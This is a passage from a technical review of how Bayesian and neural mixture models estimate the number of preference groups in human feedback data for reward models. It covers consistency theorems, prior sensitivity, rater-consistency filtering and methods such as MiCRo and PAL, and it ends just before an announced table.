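Another common strategy is to set K deliberately too high and hope that the surplus groups empty out. *Bayesian heterogeneous copula mixtures with nonparametric margins* (2026) restates Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen's finding that they do so if the parameter of the Dirichlet prior on shares is less than half the number of parameters that describe each group. Above that threshold, a surplus group can take over part of a real one, as happened in a simulation in the 2026 paper. If a single choice probability describes each group, the threshold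 is 0.5, so the common default of 1 is too high.

Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, show that the surplus groups can lose nearly all their share without disappearing from the count. They bring together results on consistency for the main kinds of mixture, assuming that the data come from a finite number of groups and that the components have the right form:

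| Model | Overall distribution of the data | Groups, weighted by share | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| K fixed at the true number | Consistent | Consistent | Known in advance |
| K fixed above the true number | Consistent | Consistent | Not consistent in general |
| Dirichlet process mixture | Consistent | Consistent | Not consistent with fixed α |
| Mixture of finite mixtures | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |

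The third column allows surplus groups whose shares go to zero, but the fourth allows none. A developer who wants predictions can therefore use any of the four models, but one who wants to count the groups must be much more selective.

### When the model has the wrong shape for a group

Those results all assume that the analyst knows what a single group's answers look like. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, dropped that assumption for mixtures of finite mixtures. They proved that if the assumed form of the components is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of groups goes to zero as data accumulate, so the estimated number keeps rising.

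Suppose everyone belongs to one group whose members' rewards vary along a smooth curve, but the model gives everybody in a group identical rewards. Adding groups improves the approximation, but no finite number reproduces the curve exactly. A small sample doesn't reveal the remaining error, so the posterior favours a few groups. As the sample grows, the error becomes detectable and the posterior shifts to a higher number. The proof first shows that the posterior concentrates on distributions ever closer to the true one, and then that for any given K, no mixture of K or fewer components can come arbitrarily close to it.

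In their simulations, Cai and colleagues fitted normal components to between 50 and 10,000 observations. When the data came from one or two normal groups, the posterior concentrated around the right number. When each group followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the estimated number rose with the sample size. It also rose when 99% of the data came from two normal groups and 1% from a Laplace distribution. That 1% was centred well away from both groups, so an analyst might fairly call it a third group, but the theorem concerns growth beyond three.

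The same pattern appeared in real data on gene activity in about 3,000 mouse brain cells. With a sample of 100 cells, the model found the number of cell types that biologists recognise. With larger samples, it found more types. A researcher who stopped at 100 cells would have confidently reported the accepted number, with no warning that it depended on the sample size.

Capping the number of groups hides the problem without solving it, because under suitable conditions the posterior concentrates on the cap. In a simulation with a prior spread evenly over one to six groups, the posterior favored six for the Laplace data. A posterior concentrated on the cap mainly shows that a higher cap would have led to more groups.

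Non-Bayesian methods have a related weakness. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) examines criteria such as the Bayesian information criterion, which the survey of ethical principles used. If none of the candidate models is correct, these criteria will, with enough data, select a number of groups whose best fit is as good as any candidate's. A model with more groups can always fit at least as well as one with fewer, so the largest candidate always qualifies. If each added group improves the fit, only the largest qualifies. According to the paper, there is no known general proof that the criteria select the smallest adequate number in this situation.

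### What happens with 500 or 10,000 observations

Theorems about unlimited data may be of little use for a study of ordinary size. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, measured how large the errors are in practice. They simulated 50 data sets of 500 observations and 50 of 10,000. Each observation had two measurements and came from one of four normally distributed groups, which made up 44%, 30%, 25% and 1% of the population. They then fitted mixtures of finite mixtures and Dirichlet process mixtures with a prior on α.

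At 500 observations, the two models gave broadly similar answers, although the Dirichlet process mixture assigned more probability to higher numbers of clusters. At 10,000 observations, the Dirichlet process mixture tended to overestimate the number, mostly by adding very small clusters. In some data sets, the most probable number was above four.

A posterior over groupings is hard to report, so researchers usually condense the thousands of groupings their software samples into one. Many summary methods start by recording how often each pair of observations shares a cluster. Chaumeny and colleagues compared several summary methods and found that the choice of method could matter far more than the choice of model. Two methods, one based on a distance called variation of information and the other developed by Mario Medvedovic and co-workers, gave exactly four clusters in all 50 of the large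 data sets. A third, which maximises an index of agreement between groupings and builds clusters by average distance, gave 161 clusters in one example.

The successful summaries worked because the spurious clusters were small and varied from one sampled grouping to the next, so they cancelled out. The 1% group remained because it was easy to recognise, with about 100 of the 10,000 observations and a position far from the other three groups. A minority whose preferences overlapped with the majority's would be harder to distinguish from an artefact.

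The summaries could not correct for a model whose components had the wrong shape. In one of the four groups, the two measurements were correlated. When the researchers fitted components that did not allow correlation, the variation-of-information summary gave seven clusters in most data sets, whichever of the two models they used. In one example, the model covered the correlated group with four overlapping components and left the other three groups intact. The count was wrong, but the result was still fairly easy to interpret because the extra clusters were subdivisions of a real group.

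They then analysed the mouse brain cells, which biologists sort into seven types, using ten genes:

| Quantity | Correlation allowed: finite mixtures | Correlation allowed: Dirichlet process | No correlation: finite mixtures | No correlation: Dirichlet process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable number of clusters | 8 | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| Variation of information, average linkage | 9 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
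| Binder's loss, average linkage | 30 | 36 | 59 | 55 |

Binder's loss is an older summary that counts the pairs on which two groupings disagree. Switching between the two priors on the number of groups changed the most probable number by at most two. Changing the assumed shape of a group doubled that number, and changing the summary could multiply it by about four. Agreement with the biologists' types stayed between 0.33 and 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. All these tests used normal components, though, and none used data on choices.

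### Short records of binary choices

A gene measurement can take infinitely many values, but in preference data, three two-way choices can produce only eight different records. This difference affects all of these theorems.

Miller and Harrison's negative result also applies to choice data. Their longer paper covers data with finitely many possible values, including binomial data, which count how often someone picks one of two options. When there are only finitely many possible records and each has a positive probability, splitting one person from a cluster can worsen the fit by no more than a fixed factor, while the number of people who could be split off grows without limit as the sample grows. A Dirichlet process mixture with fixed α therefore fails to settle on the true number of groups, whether or not that number is identified.

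The positive results carry over less well. Nobile's theorem applies only when the mixture is identifiable, and with short records it is identifiable only for a small number of groups. A mixture of finite mixtures also gives some probability to every larger number of groups. Miller and Harrison note that consistency may still be possible within the identifiable range. With three answers per person, an analyst would have to cap the number of groups at two to stay within that range, and be sure that the true number is no higher.

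Outside the range, the posterior can look informative when it is not. Suppose each person gives one answer, and an analyst compares one group with two, using priors that make every choice probability and every group share equally likely. If half the people pick option a, unlimited data multiply the odds in favour of two groups by 1.39, which turns even odds into a 58% probability. If 90% pick a, the multiplier is 0.65 and the probability is 39%. Neither figure depends on how many groups there really are. They differ because the average of two random numbers tends to fall near the middle, so the two-group prior makes an even split more probable than the one-group prior does.

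With three answers from each person, the data can distinguish one group from several. But the odds of two groups versus five still approach a limit that the prior determines.

Putting a prior on α is no easier to justify. The proof by Ascolani and colleagues requires groups so distinct that no observation could have come from two of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every group gives every sequence of answers a positive probability, so the groups never meet this requirement. Consistency might still hold, but their theorem does not prove it.

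The theorem of Cai and colleagues does not apply, for the opposite reason. It assumes that no two finite mixtures produce the same data, which is false for short binary records. It also requires a population that finite mixtures can approximate ever more closely but never match. With 2K − 1 repeated answers per person, K groups can match any population exactly. Two groups are enough for three answers, and five are enough for nine. There is therefore no reason to expect the estimated number of groups to grow without limit as more people join. It may well grow if each person answers more questions, because longer records can reveal more differences between people.

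This is of limited help when records are long. If people answer 20 questions, there are more than a million possible records, and the number of groups needed to match the population exactly may be far larger than any study could detect. The estimated number of groups could then keep rising with sample size across all realistic samples, as it does for gene data. In many preference data sets, each person also sees different prompts, so only the reward function links one answer to another. None of these theorems directly addresses that setting.

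*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model preference data in which people rank several responses instead of choosing between two. It adapts an earlier theorem to show that a mixture of K groups is not identified if each ranking has 2K − 1 responses or fewer. For example, suppose half the people rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each person is shown only three of the four, the rankings look the same as they would if the halves' full rankings were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The two populations differ only in whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no ranking of three responses contains both pairs.

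They trained a small language model on simulated rankings from two, three or four groups. With three or four groups, the model sorted pairwise comparisons into groups no better than random guessing, but it recovered the true groups from longer rankings. This does not contradict the earlier result for single choices among three responses, because that result assumes that rewards are linear in known features and Li and colleagues' theorem does not.

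When real rankings are too short, their method generates extra responses with a language model and places them all below the responses that people ranked. The lengthened rankings identify the groups if the extra responses have different scores within each group. Part of the information therefore comes from assuming that people would have ranked the generated responses last. In a check with models trained to score responses, over 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones, so the assumption was often but not always right. The developer also chooses the number of groups, K, so the method can help find who belongs to each group but not how many groups there are.

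There may also be more than one correct number. *Information Gap and Feasibility-Aware Inference in Binomial Logistic Mixtures* (2026) examines repeated yes-or-no outcomes whose probabilities follow a logistic formula that differs between groups. It identifies conditions in which a standard criterion correctly selects two groups, but the groups are too similar to tell who belongs to which. A second criterion, which penalises uncertainty about membership, selects one. A developer who wants to describe the population would prefer the first answer, but one who plans to give each person a model trained for their group would find the second more useful, because two models would be of little benefit if nobody could tell which one each person should get.

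## How do assumed group sizes and spread change the groups that are found?

An analyst who estimates the number of groups from the data must still make assumptions about how unequal the groups are in size, how far apart they are, and how much members of the same group differ. These assumptions are often default settings in the software, and changing any of them can change how many groups are found in the same data.

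### Sizes

In a Dirichlet process mixture, the concentration parameter α controls both the number of clusters and their sizes. Before anyone has made a choice, the expected number of clusters among n people is the sum of each person's chance of starting a new one:

Σ α/(α + i − 1), summed over i = 1, …, n

Under the urn scheme, the second person joins the first with probability 1/(1 + α). The order in which people draw doesn't affect how probable a grouping is, so any two people share a group with that same probability. Lee (2026), in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, also gives the chance that a random person belongs to a group with more than half the population, which is 0.5^α. For 1,500 people, these formulas give:

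| α | Expected clusters | Expected clusters with fewer than 15 people | Chance that two people share a group | Chance that a person is in a majority group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 29 | 16 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The process tends to produce a few large clusters and many tiny ones because large clusters attract the most newcomers, so a cluster that starts late rarely catches up. When α is 1, the expected number of clusters with exactly a members under the prior is 1/a, which means an average of one cluster with one member, half a cluster with two and a third of a cluster with three. At the same α, there is a 69% chance that some cluster holds more than half of the 1,500 people.

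Because α controls both the number of groups and their relative sizes, an analyst can't use it to specify a few groups of similar size. Lee calibrated priors on α to expect five clusters among 100 units. Under these priors, a random unit had a 53% to 61% chance of belonging to a majority group, which would surprise an analyst who had five groups of similar size in mind.

A mixture of finite mixtures can favour equal sizes instead. Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, compare it with the Dirichlet process for a given number of clusters. Under the Dirichlet process, the probability of a set of sizes is proportional to the product of 1/size over the clusters. Under the mixture of finite mixtures, it is roughly proportional to the product of size^(γ − 1), where γ is the parameter of the Dirichlet prior on shares. If γ is 1, all sets of sizes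 are equally probable, and larger values favour equal sizes.

The difference matters for a 1% minority. If 1,500 people fall into two clusters, the prior probability that the smaller one has at most 15 members is 42% under the Dirichlet process and 2% under the finite model with γ at 1. With γ at 10, it is less than one in a trillion. The Dirichlet process therefore allows for small minorities, but it also finds some that don't exist. A strong preference for equal sizes almost rules out small minorities in advance.

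Assumed group sizes also affect which people the model assigns to the minority. Suppose the minority's 15 members pick option a with probability 0.9, the other 1,485 people pick it with probability 0.1, and the model has both probabilities right. If the model also has the right group sizes, someone who picks a once has only an 8% chance of belonging to the minority, and it takes three such answers in a row to raise that above half. After one answer each, the model would therefore assign nobody to the minority. A model that assumes equal group sizes would assign everyone who picked a to the minority, about 162 people, 92% of whom belong to the majority.

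These settings can greatly change the results on real data. Grün and colleagues analysed the 82 galaxy speeds under 384 combinations of priors. Raising the Dirichlet parameter from 0.01 to 1 and then to 10 increased the average estimate from 3.0 clusters to 5.6 and then 7.3. The prior on the number of groups had a smaller effect, moving the average between 4.0 and 6.8. Individual combinations gave between 2 and 20 clusters. *Informed Bayesian Finite Mixture Models via Asymmetric Dirichlet Priors* (2023) found that the estimate for the same data followed the number of clusters the prior favoured, because the model divided the two big clusters fairly arbitrarily.

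The prior has the most influence when there is little information about each person or unit. Lee simulated trials at 100 sites whose true effects came from 5, 10 or 30 components, with estimates so noisy that neighbouring components were hard to tell apart. With a common default prior, the estimate was about 1.5 clusters in all three cases. With a prior centred on 30 clusters, the estimate was about 25 when the true number was 30, but the data contributed little to this result. In the five-component case, a prior that made a majority group less likely raised the estimate from 1.75 clusters to 3.00. This change of prior affected the number of clusters much more than the estimated variation between sites, which stayed at about 0.30.

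### Distance between groups

A model also needs a prior on where the groups' preferences lie, and a wide prior may seem cautious. Take two blocs of 50 people, such as samples from two countries, and suppose we can directly measure the weight each person puts on some feature of a response. The blocs' average weights are −0.3 and +0.3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each bloc. Are the blocs two groups, or one group whose samples happened to differ?

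The Bayes factor answers this by dividing the probability of the data under two groups by their probability under one. Each group's true mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, so τ is the assumed between-group spread. Averaging the likelihood over this prior gives, for a group of n people with observed mean m,

(1 + nτ²)^(−1/2) × exp(−nm² / (2(1 + nτ²)))

times a term for how far people lie from their group's observed mean. With two groups, this expression appears twice, with n = 50 and m = ±0.3. With one group, it appears once, with n = 100 and m = 0. But everyone is then measured from a shared mean of 0, which multiplies the probability by exp(−100 × 0.3²/2) = exp(−4.5). Dividing one result by the other gives

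Bayes factor = [√(1 + 100τ²) / (1 + 50τ²)] × exp(4.5 × 50τ² / (1 + 50τ²))

The first factor is a penalty for the extra group, and the second is the improvement in fit.

| τ | Penalty | Improvement in fit | Bayes factor for two groups | Probability of two groups, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 0.46 | 55 | 25 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 82 | 16 | 94% |
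| 10 | 0.020 | 90 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 90 | 0.18 | 15% |

Once τ exceeds 1, the fit hardly improves but the penalty keeps growing, and the Bayes factor is roughly 18/τ. Given the data, each bloc's mean probably lies within about 0.14 of its observed value. A wider prior spreads its probability over more values, so less of it falls in that narrow range. This penalty applies once to the one-group model, for its single mean, and twice to the two-group model. A wider prior therefore favours fewer groups.

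If there are two groups, the estimates of the blocs' means barely change, from ±0.294 when τ is 1 to ±0.300 when τ is 100. An analyst could report nearly the same difference between the blocs under both priors but reach opposite conclusions about whether they are separate groups.

Statisticians call this the Lindley–Bartlett effect. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces it to a 1957 paper by Lindley and Bartlett's correction the same year. In the example, the difference between the blocs is three standard errors, so a conventional significance test would reject a single group with a p-value of 0.003, but at τ = 100 the Bayes factor favours a single group by more than five to one. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) describes the extreme case, in which a prior of infinite variance always leads to the simpler model,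 whatever the data.

*Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) calls it a common fallacy to assume that a diffuse prior adequately represents a lack of knowledge. The problem is clear from the choices such a prior implies. If two responses differ by one unit of the feature, someone with a weight of 0.3 picks the response with more of it 57% of the time. When τ is 100, the prior implies that in 96% of groups, a person with the group's average weight would pick the same one of these two responses at least 99% of the time. Few analysts believe this, and those who choose a wide prior to avoid taking a position may not realise they have assumed it.

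Widening the prior can increase or decrease the number of groups found. When τ is very small, the model assumes that groups are nearly identical, which weakens the evidence for two. The Bayes factor peaks at about 25 when τ is 0.4, then falls as τ grows. Grün and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in the galaxy data. As they raised the variance of the prior on group means from 6.3 to 20, 100 and 630, the average number of clusters went from 5.4 to 6.7, 5.2 and 3.9. Earlier researchers had recommended the widest of these priors as weakly informative.

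The two-bloc example is easier than most real problems because the analyst knows who belongs to each bloc. Two equal bell curves produce two visible peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and the blocs' means are 0.6 standard deviations apart. A model that had to find the blocs from the 100 weights alone would be fitting data very close to a single bell curve.

### Variation within a group

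Assuming that people within a group don't vary can also produce groups where none exist. When each person answers a question three times, two groups with no internal variation can exactly match the answers of any population, even one that forms a continuum with no natural dividing line. For example, if people's probabilities of picking option a are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the analyst will find two groups of equal size that pick a with probabilities 0.21 and 0.79.

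A skewed continuum can even look like a majority and a minority. Suppose people who almost never pick a are the most common, and the number of people falls in a straight line to zero as the probability of picking a rises to 1. If each person answers three times, the answers have the same distribution as those from a population with a majority of 64% who pick a 16% of the time and a minority of 36% who pick it 64% of the time. A fourth answer from each person helps only a little, because the share of people who split their four answers evenly is 20% in the continuum and 18% in the two-group population, and that difference is hard to detect with 1,500 people.

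Allowing members of a group to differ reduces this risk, but the analyst must then decide how much they can differ. In the galaxy study, the prior on within-group variance acted like four extra observations added to each group. As Grün and colleagues raised the standard deviation of those observations from 0.5 to 2.5 thousand kilometres per second, the average number of clusters fell from 6.9 to 3.5. A model that assumes narrow groups may split a continuum into pieces, while one that assumes wide groups may merge a real minority into a larger group. Grün and colleagues suspect that something like this merging occurred under their tightest prior on group means, when a few unusually fast galaxies were combined with the main body of the data in one broad component. They cite Christian Hennig and Tim Liao's view that a data set has no unique "true" clusters, and that the analyst must specify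 what a cluster looks like before asking how many there are.

### Strong preferences, careful answers and opposed values

People can also differ in how strongly or consistently they answer, and a model may wrongly treat this as a difference in values. Suppose two people agree that response a is better, but one picks it 88% of the time and the other, who is in a hurry, picks it 62% of the time. Given enough answers, a mixture model that allows no variation within groups will tend to place them in different groups.

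Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model such differences directly. They extend direct preference optimisation by replacing the fixed rationality parameter β with a distribution of positive values:

P(a preferred to b) = the average of σ(β(r(a) − r(b))) over the distribution of β

Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on PRISM, a data set in which more than 1,500 people from varied backgrounds judged chatbot responses. A language model compared the trained model's responses with those of a baseline. One small model won 51% of these comparisons with ordinary training, and 60% and 62% with the two versions of MixDPO. On a more uniform data set about helpfulness and harmlessness, one version raised the win rate slightly and the other lowered it from 69% to 58%. The fitted distribution of β was also narrower on that data set. They propose the variance of this distribution as a measure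 of how much preference strength varies.

That interpretation assumes people agree about which response is better. Because β is always positive, everyone in the model favours the response with the higher reward, and people differ only in how reliably they choose it. Imai and colleagues say their method models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, rather than disagreement about what quality is.

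Single answers cannot show whether people differ only in the strength of their preferences, because opposed preferences cancel out. If three-quarters of people share a set of preferences and a quarter hold exactly the opposite ones, a model that allows only differences in strength could fit their answers well by treating half the population as nearly indifferent. A quarter of the population would still want the reverse of what the model recommends.

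Repeated answers from the same person could reveal the opposition, but MixDPO could not use them because it draws a new β for every comparison and does not track who gave which answer.

Economists who study choices face the same problem. They distinguish taste, which is how much people care about each feature relative to the others, from scale, which is how decisively they choose. Suppose three people put weights of (2, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 2) on accuracy and brevity. The first two have the same tastes, because both care twice as much about accuracy as about brevity, but the second chooses more decisively. The third has different tastes, because they care more about brevity.

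Choice modellers have long disagreed about whether data can separate scale from taste across a population. Some treat scale as a real trait that should have its own distribution. Others reply that choices depend only on scale multiplied by taste, so a model with separate distributions for the two just adds an assumption about how their product varies. The algebra supports the second view, but scale cancels out of the ratios between a person's weights, so an analyst with enough answers from each person can still compare tastes by comparing those ratios. This is not possible with MixDPO, which combines all the features of a response into one reward. The standard Bradley–Terry model is even more limited because, as Fang and colleagues point out, it can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards.

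### Does filtering out inconsistent raters remove noise?

Some answers may not express a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly correlated. He concluded that many people had no real opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that preference data for language models contain many non-attitudes. If so, a mixture model could put people without opinions in a separate group, with rewards close to zero, and represent that group as having another set of values.

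Their most direct evidence comes from people who rated the same material more than once. One PRISM participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, 136 (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers examined 44 of these pairs in which the prompt and response were identical, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They chose these cases because the scores differed, so the breakdown does not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

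The paper's best-known result is that, for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's judgment of whether the prompt is harmful. The result uses *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a data set in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Here Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency without repeating questions. They used language models to sort the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of prompts that the same person had rated.

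This measure can penalise careful judgment. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so prompts on one theme can deserve very different ratings. Someone who rates each prompt by its severity tends to score as less consistent than someone who gives every prompt about self-harm the same high rating.

The filtering also meant dropping half the raters. Ghafouri and colleagues split the 100 raters at the median level of inconsistency, then repeatedly drew five raters at a time from the full pool and from each half. Compared with the full pool, the majority judgment changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. They do not explain how they arrived at 18.6%, but the two counts add up to 28, which is 18.7% of 150, so the headline figure may combine both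 comparisons.

Removing raters at random would probably also cause some of these reversals, but the paper does not report that comparison. The data set contains many borderline prompts because its creators wanted to study disagreement. If 55 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random 50 of those 100 will have a majority on the other side about 12% of the time.

A second headline figure, a 13-point shift in the average rating, is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The difference is still substantial, and the less consistent raters were more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable answers bias the data towards permissiveness. But the same pattern would appear if permissive people judged prompts case by case and strict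 people judged them by topic. The filter would then remove a group with different values and make the remaining raters look more united than the population is.

Information about the raters does not settle the question. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower harm ratings, while people who had experienced more toxic behaviour online gave higher ones. These and other traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent raters were. The less consistent raters are therefore not an obvious demographic group, but they could still share a more permissive view of harm.

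Repeating some questions would be a better test, because people with settled permissive views should give similar low ratings both times. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also note that someone who understands "harmful" differently from others can apply that meaning consistently, so researchers would see a stable view in the repeated answers but not that the person was answering a different question.

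## What happens to pluralistic reward models when the assumed number of groups changes?

Most developers of pluralistic reward models choose the number of groups, K, before training. The simplest way to see how much this choice matters is to retrain with different values of K and compare the results. Several research teams have done this, usually to find a good K for their method, and mostly on data that had groups built into it beforehand.

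### How the models set K and assign people

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that developers of newer models use as a baseline. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a language model on people's choices.) The method takes K as an input and starts with K reward models. It then alternates between assigning each person to the reward model that makes their choices most probable and retraining each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it.

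EM-DPO spreads each person across groups in proportion to their posterior probabilities, but this method puts each person in a single group. Its assignment step also leaves out the groups' shares, which is equivalent to assuming that all groups are the same size. This can place many members of the majority in a small minority, as in the earlier example of 15 people among 1,500.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) uses prototypes instead of separate groups. In one version of the model, responses and people have positions in the same learned space, and people prefer responses closer to their ideal point. Each person's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes, so someone can be 70% one prototype and 30% another. With three prototypes, the model can represent only people whose ideal points lie in the triangle between them. K therefore limits the range of preferences that the model can represent,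 but people can differ continuously within that range. To place a new person, the model needs to learn only K weights.

MiCRo, the mixture model of Shen and colleagues, assigns answers, rather than people, to groups. It adds K small scoring layers, called heads, to an existing reward model, and a network called a router weights the heads based on the prompt. *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a reward model separate from the PRISM data set of chatbot ratings, uses a similar design. Each of its heads gives a response a normal distribution of rewards instead of a single score, which makes the model a mixture of Gaussians. A large standard deviation moves a head's predicted chance that people will pick the response with the higher mean closer to 50%. If the means differ by 2, that chance is 87% when both standard deviations are 0.3, the smallest value allowed, and 61% when both are 5,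 the largest.

Some developers choose K to fit a budget. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, note that a company selling powered exoskeletons for medical use in the United States must provide software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. This would be very expensive if every user had a separate control policy. Their method, PREC, therefore lets the company choose how many policies it can afford to check, however many kinds of user there are.

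PREC also assigns each person to one group, but it trains each group's reward function on everyone's labels, with a weight of 1 for members' labels and 0.05 for other people's. This keeps small groups from overfitting to a handful of labels, but it also makes their reward functions less distinct. If 30 users each give the same number of labels, non-members' labels make up 5% of the training weight for a group of 15 and 41% for a group of two.

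### Too few groups

Chakraborty and colleagues show what can happen when a reward model assumes one group but the population has two. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, trained a single reward model on their combined choices, and varied the ratio of the groups in the training data. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

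| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

At 10:1, the model predicts the minority's choices worse than chance, yet its weighted accuracy is the same as at 1:1. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have no reason to try a larger K.

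With K set to 2, the researchers' method sorted all 60 simulated training users into the correct groups within four rounds. The researchers knew there were two groups, and they did not test a larger K in their main experiments.

Chen and colleagues varied K, the number of prototypes, in a simulation of 100 people who belonged to three groups. Accuracy was 72% with one prototype, 84% with two and 91% with three. With one prototype, the model placed it near the centre of the three true groups. With two, it placed one close to a true group and the other roughly midway between the remaining two, so the second prototype averaged those groups' preferences and matched neither. The test stopped at the true number of groups, so it does not show what happens when K is too large.

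They also simulated users with between two and six personas, such as an interest in art or mathematics, who said whether they agreed with various statements. They tried up to eight prototypes. Given enough data, accuracy for users in the training set rose towards 100% as the number of prototypes, K, approached the true number of personas. But with a larger K, the model needed more answers from each new user to learn the extra weights.

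Their largest improvement was on a data set of summaries of Reddit posts, in which most users always preferred the longer summary and the rest always preferred the shorter one. Moving from one prototype to two raised the accuracy of their best model from 60% to 93%. These preferences are opposites, so a single reward function could not satisfy both groups on any pair.

### How MiCRo weights its heads

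MiCRo's sensitivity to K depends partly on its training loss, which has two terms. For a prompt x on which someone chose response a over response b, the loss is

−log Σ f_k(x) σ(r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b)) + 0.5 Σ f_k(x) log f_k(x), with both sums over k = 1, …, K

where f_k(x) is the weight that the router gives to head k. The first term is small when the mixture gives the observed choice a high probability. The second is the penalty, mentioned earlier, that pulls the weights towards equality. Shen and colleagues set its coefficient to 0.5.

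That coefficient is large enough to distort the apparent size of groups. Suppose 90% of the answers to a prompt come from people who pick option a with probability 0.9, and 10% from people who pick it with probability 0.1. If two heads match these groups exactly and stay fixed, the loss is lowest when the minority's head has a weight of 27%, nearly three times the minority's true share.

The penalty also has a stronger effect as K grows. Suppose one head gives every observed choice on a prompt a probability of 0.9, and all the others give it 0.1. With two heads, the best head receives a weight of 0.88, but with ten it receives only 0.62. Changing K therefore also changes the assumption about group sizes. The penalty also favors redundant heads, because making several heads nearly identical reduces it. If five of the ten heads gave each choice a probability of 0.9, together they would again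 receive a weight of 0.88.

The first term does not penalize such redundancy, because it depends only on the weighted average of the heads' predictions. The training pairs are also anonymous, so the model cannot use repeated answers from one person to tell real heads from redundant ones.

### Too many groups

Shen and colleagues tested several values of K on two data sets. In HelpSteer2, people rated responses on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. RPR covers nine attributes, including factual accuracy, creativity and humour. For each attribute, they treated the response that did better as the preferred one. They left out training pairs in which the same response was preferred on every attribute, then mixed the rest without giving the model the attribute behind each preference.

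On RPR, accuracy was lower with one or five heads and stable with more. It averaged 66% across the nine attributes with one head, and 92% with ten when the researchers used the best head for each attribute. They conclude that using too many heads is fairly harmless, because redundant heads tend to receive low weights and the best head performs about as well, while using too few leaves the model unable to represent some preferences. They also suggest removing heads whose predictions are highly correlated.

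Other results support this conclusion for prediction. Chen and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that used five clusters on the Reddit data, which contain only two groups. The earlier method was 91.1% accurate for users in the training set, compared with 91.0% when it used a separate model for each user. Zhou and colleagues tried 1, 4, 8 and 12 heads and found that 4, 8 and 12 all beat a single head, although performance declined slightly with too many heads. This fits the earlier consistency results for mixtures with surplus components.

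Both teams that used routers found that a large K made the router harder to train. In MiCRo's second stage, the router also receives a description of what the user wants, such as a technically accurate explanation, and learns from a few examples which heads suit that description. For each example, the method multiplies each head's current weight by p^(1/τ), where p is the probability that the head gave to the observed choice, then rescales the weights and trains the router towards them. This would be Bayes' rule if τ were 1, but Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.0001 on RPR, so each choice counts as much as 10,000 identical choices would under Bayes' rule.

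That setting could cause trouble when heads are almost the same. If one head gives a choice a probability of 0.91 and another gives it 0.90, almost all the weight goes to the first, and the order may reverse on the next example. The router would then have to learn a target that switches between nearly identical heads for no useful reason, which may be part of why a larger K requires more labelled examples.

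### Does each head represent a group?

Stable accuracy does not show that the heads correspond to real groups, partly because in the first stage Shen and colleagues tested every head on every attribute and reported each attribute's highest score. Adding a head cannot lower that score unless it makes the other heads worse, and it may raise it by luck. RPR has about 78 test pairs per attribute. If every head had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best of five would score about 85% and the best of ten about 87%. The real effect is probably smaller, because the heads share an underlying model and tend to make the same errors.

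The best-head score also assumes that someone already knows which head to use. When the router selected the head after training on 50 labelled examples per attribute, average accuracy on RPR was 82% instead of 92%.

The paper's per-head results suggest that the ten heads represent far fewer than ten kinds of preference. In the table below, an accuracy well below 50% on an attribute means that the head consistently gives the higher score to the response that does worse on it.

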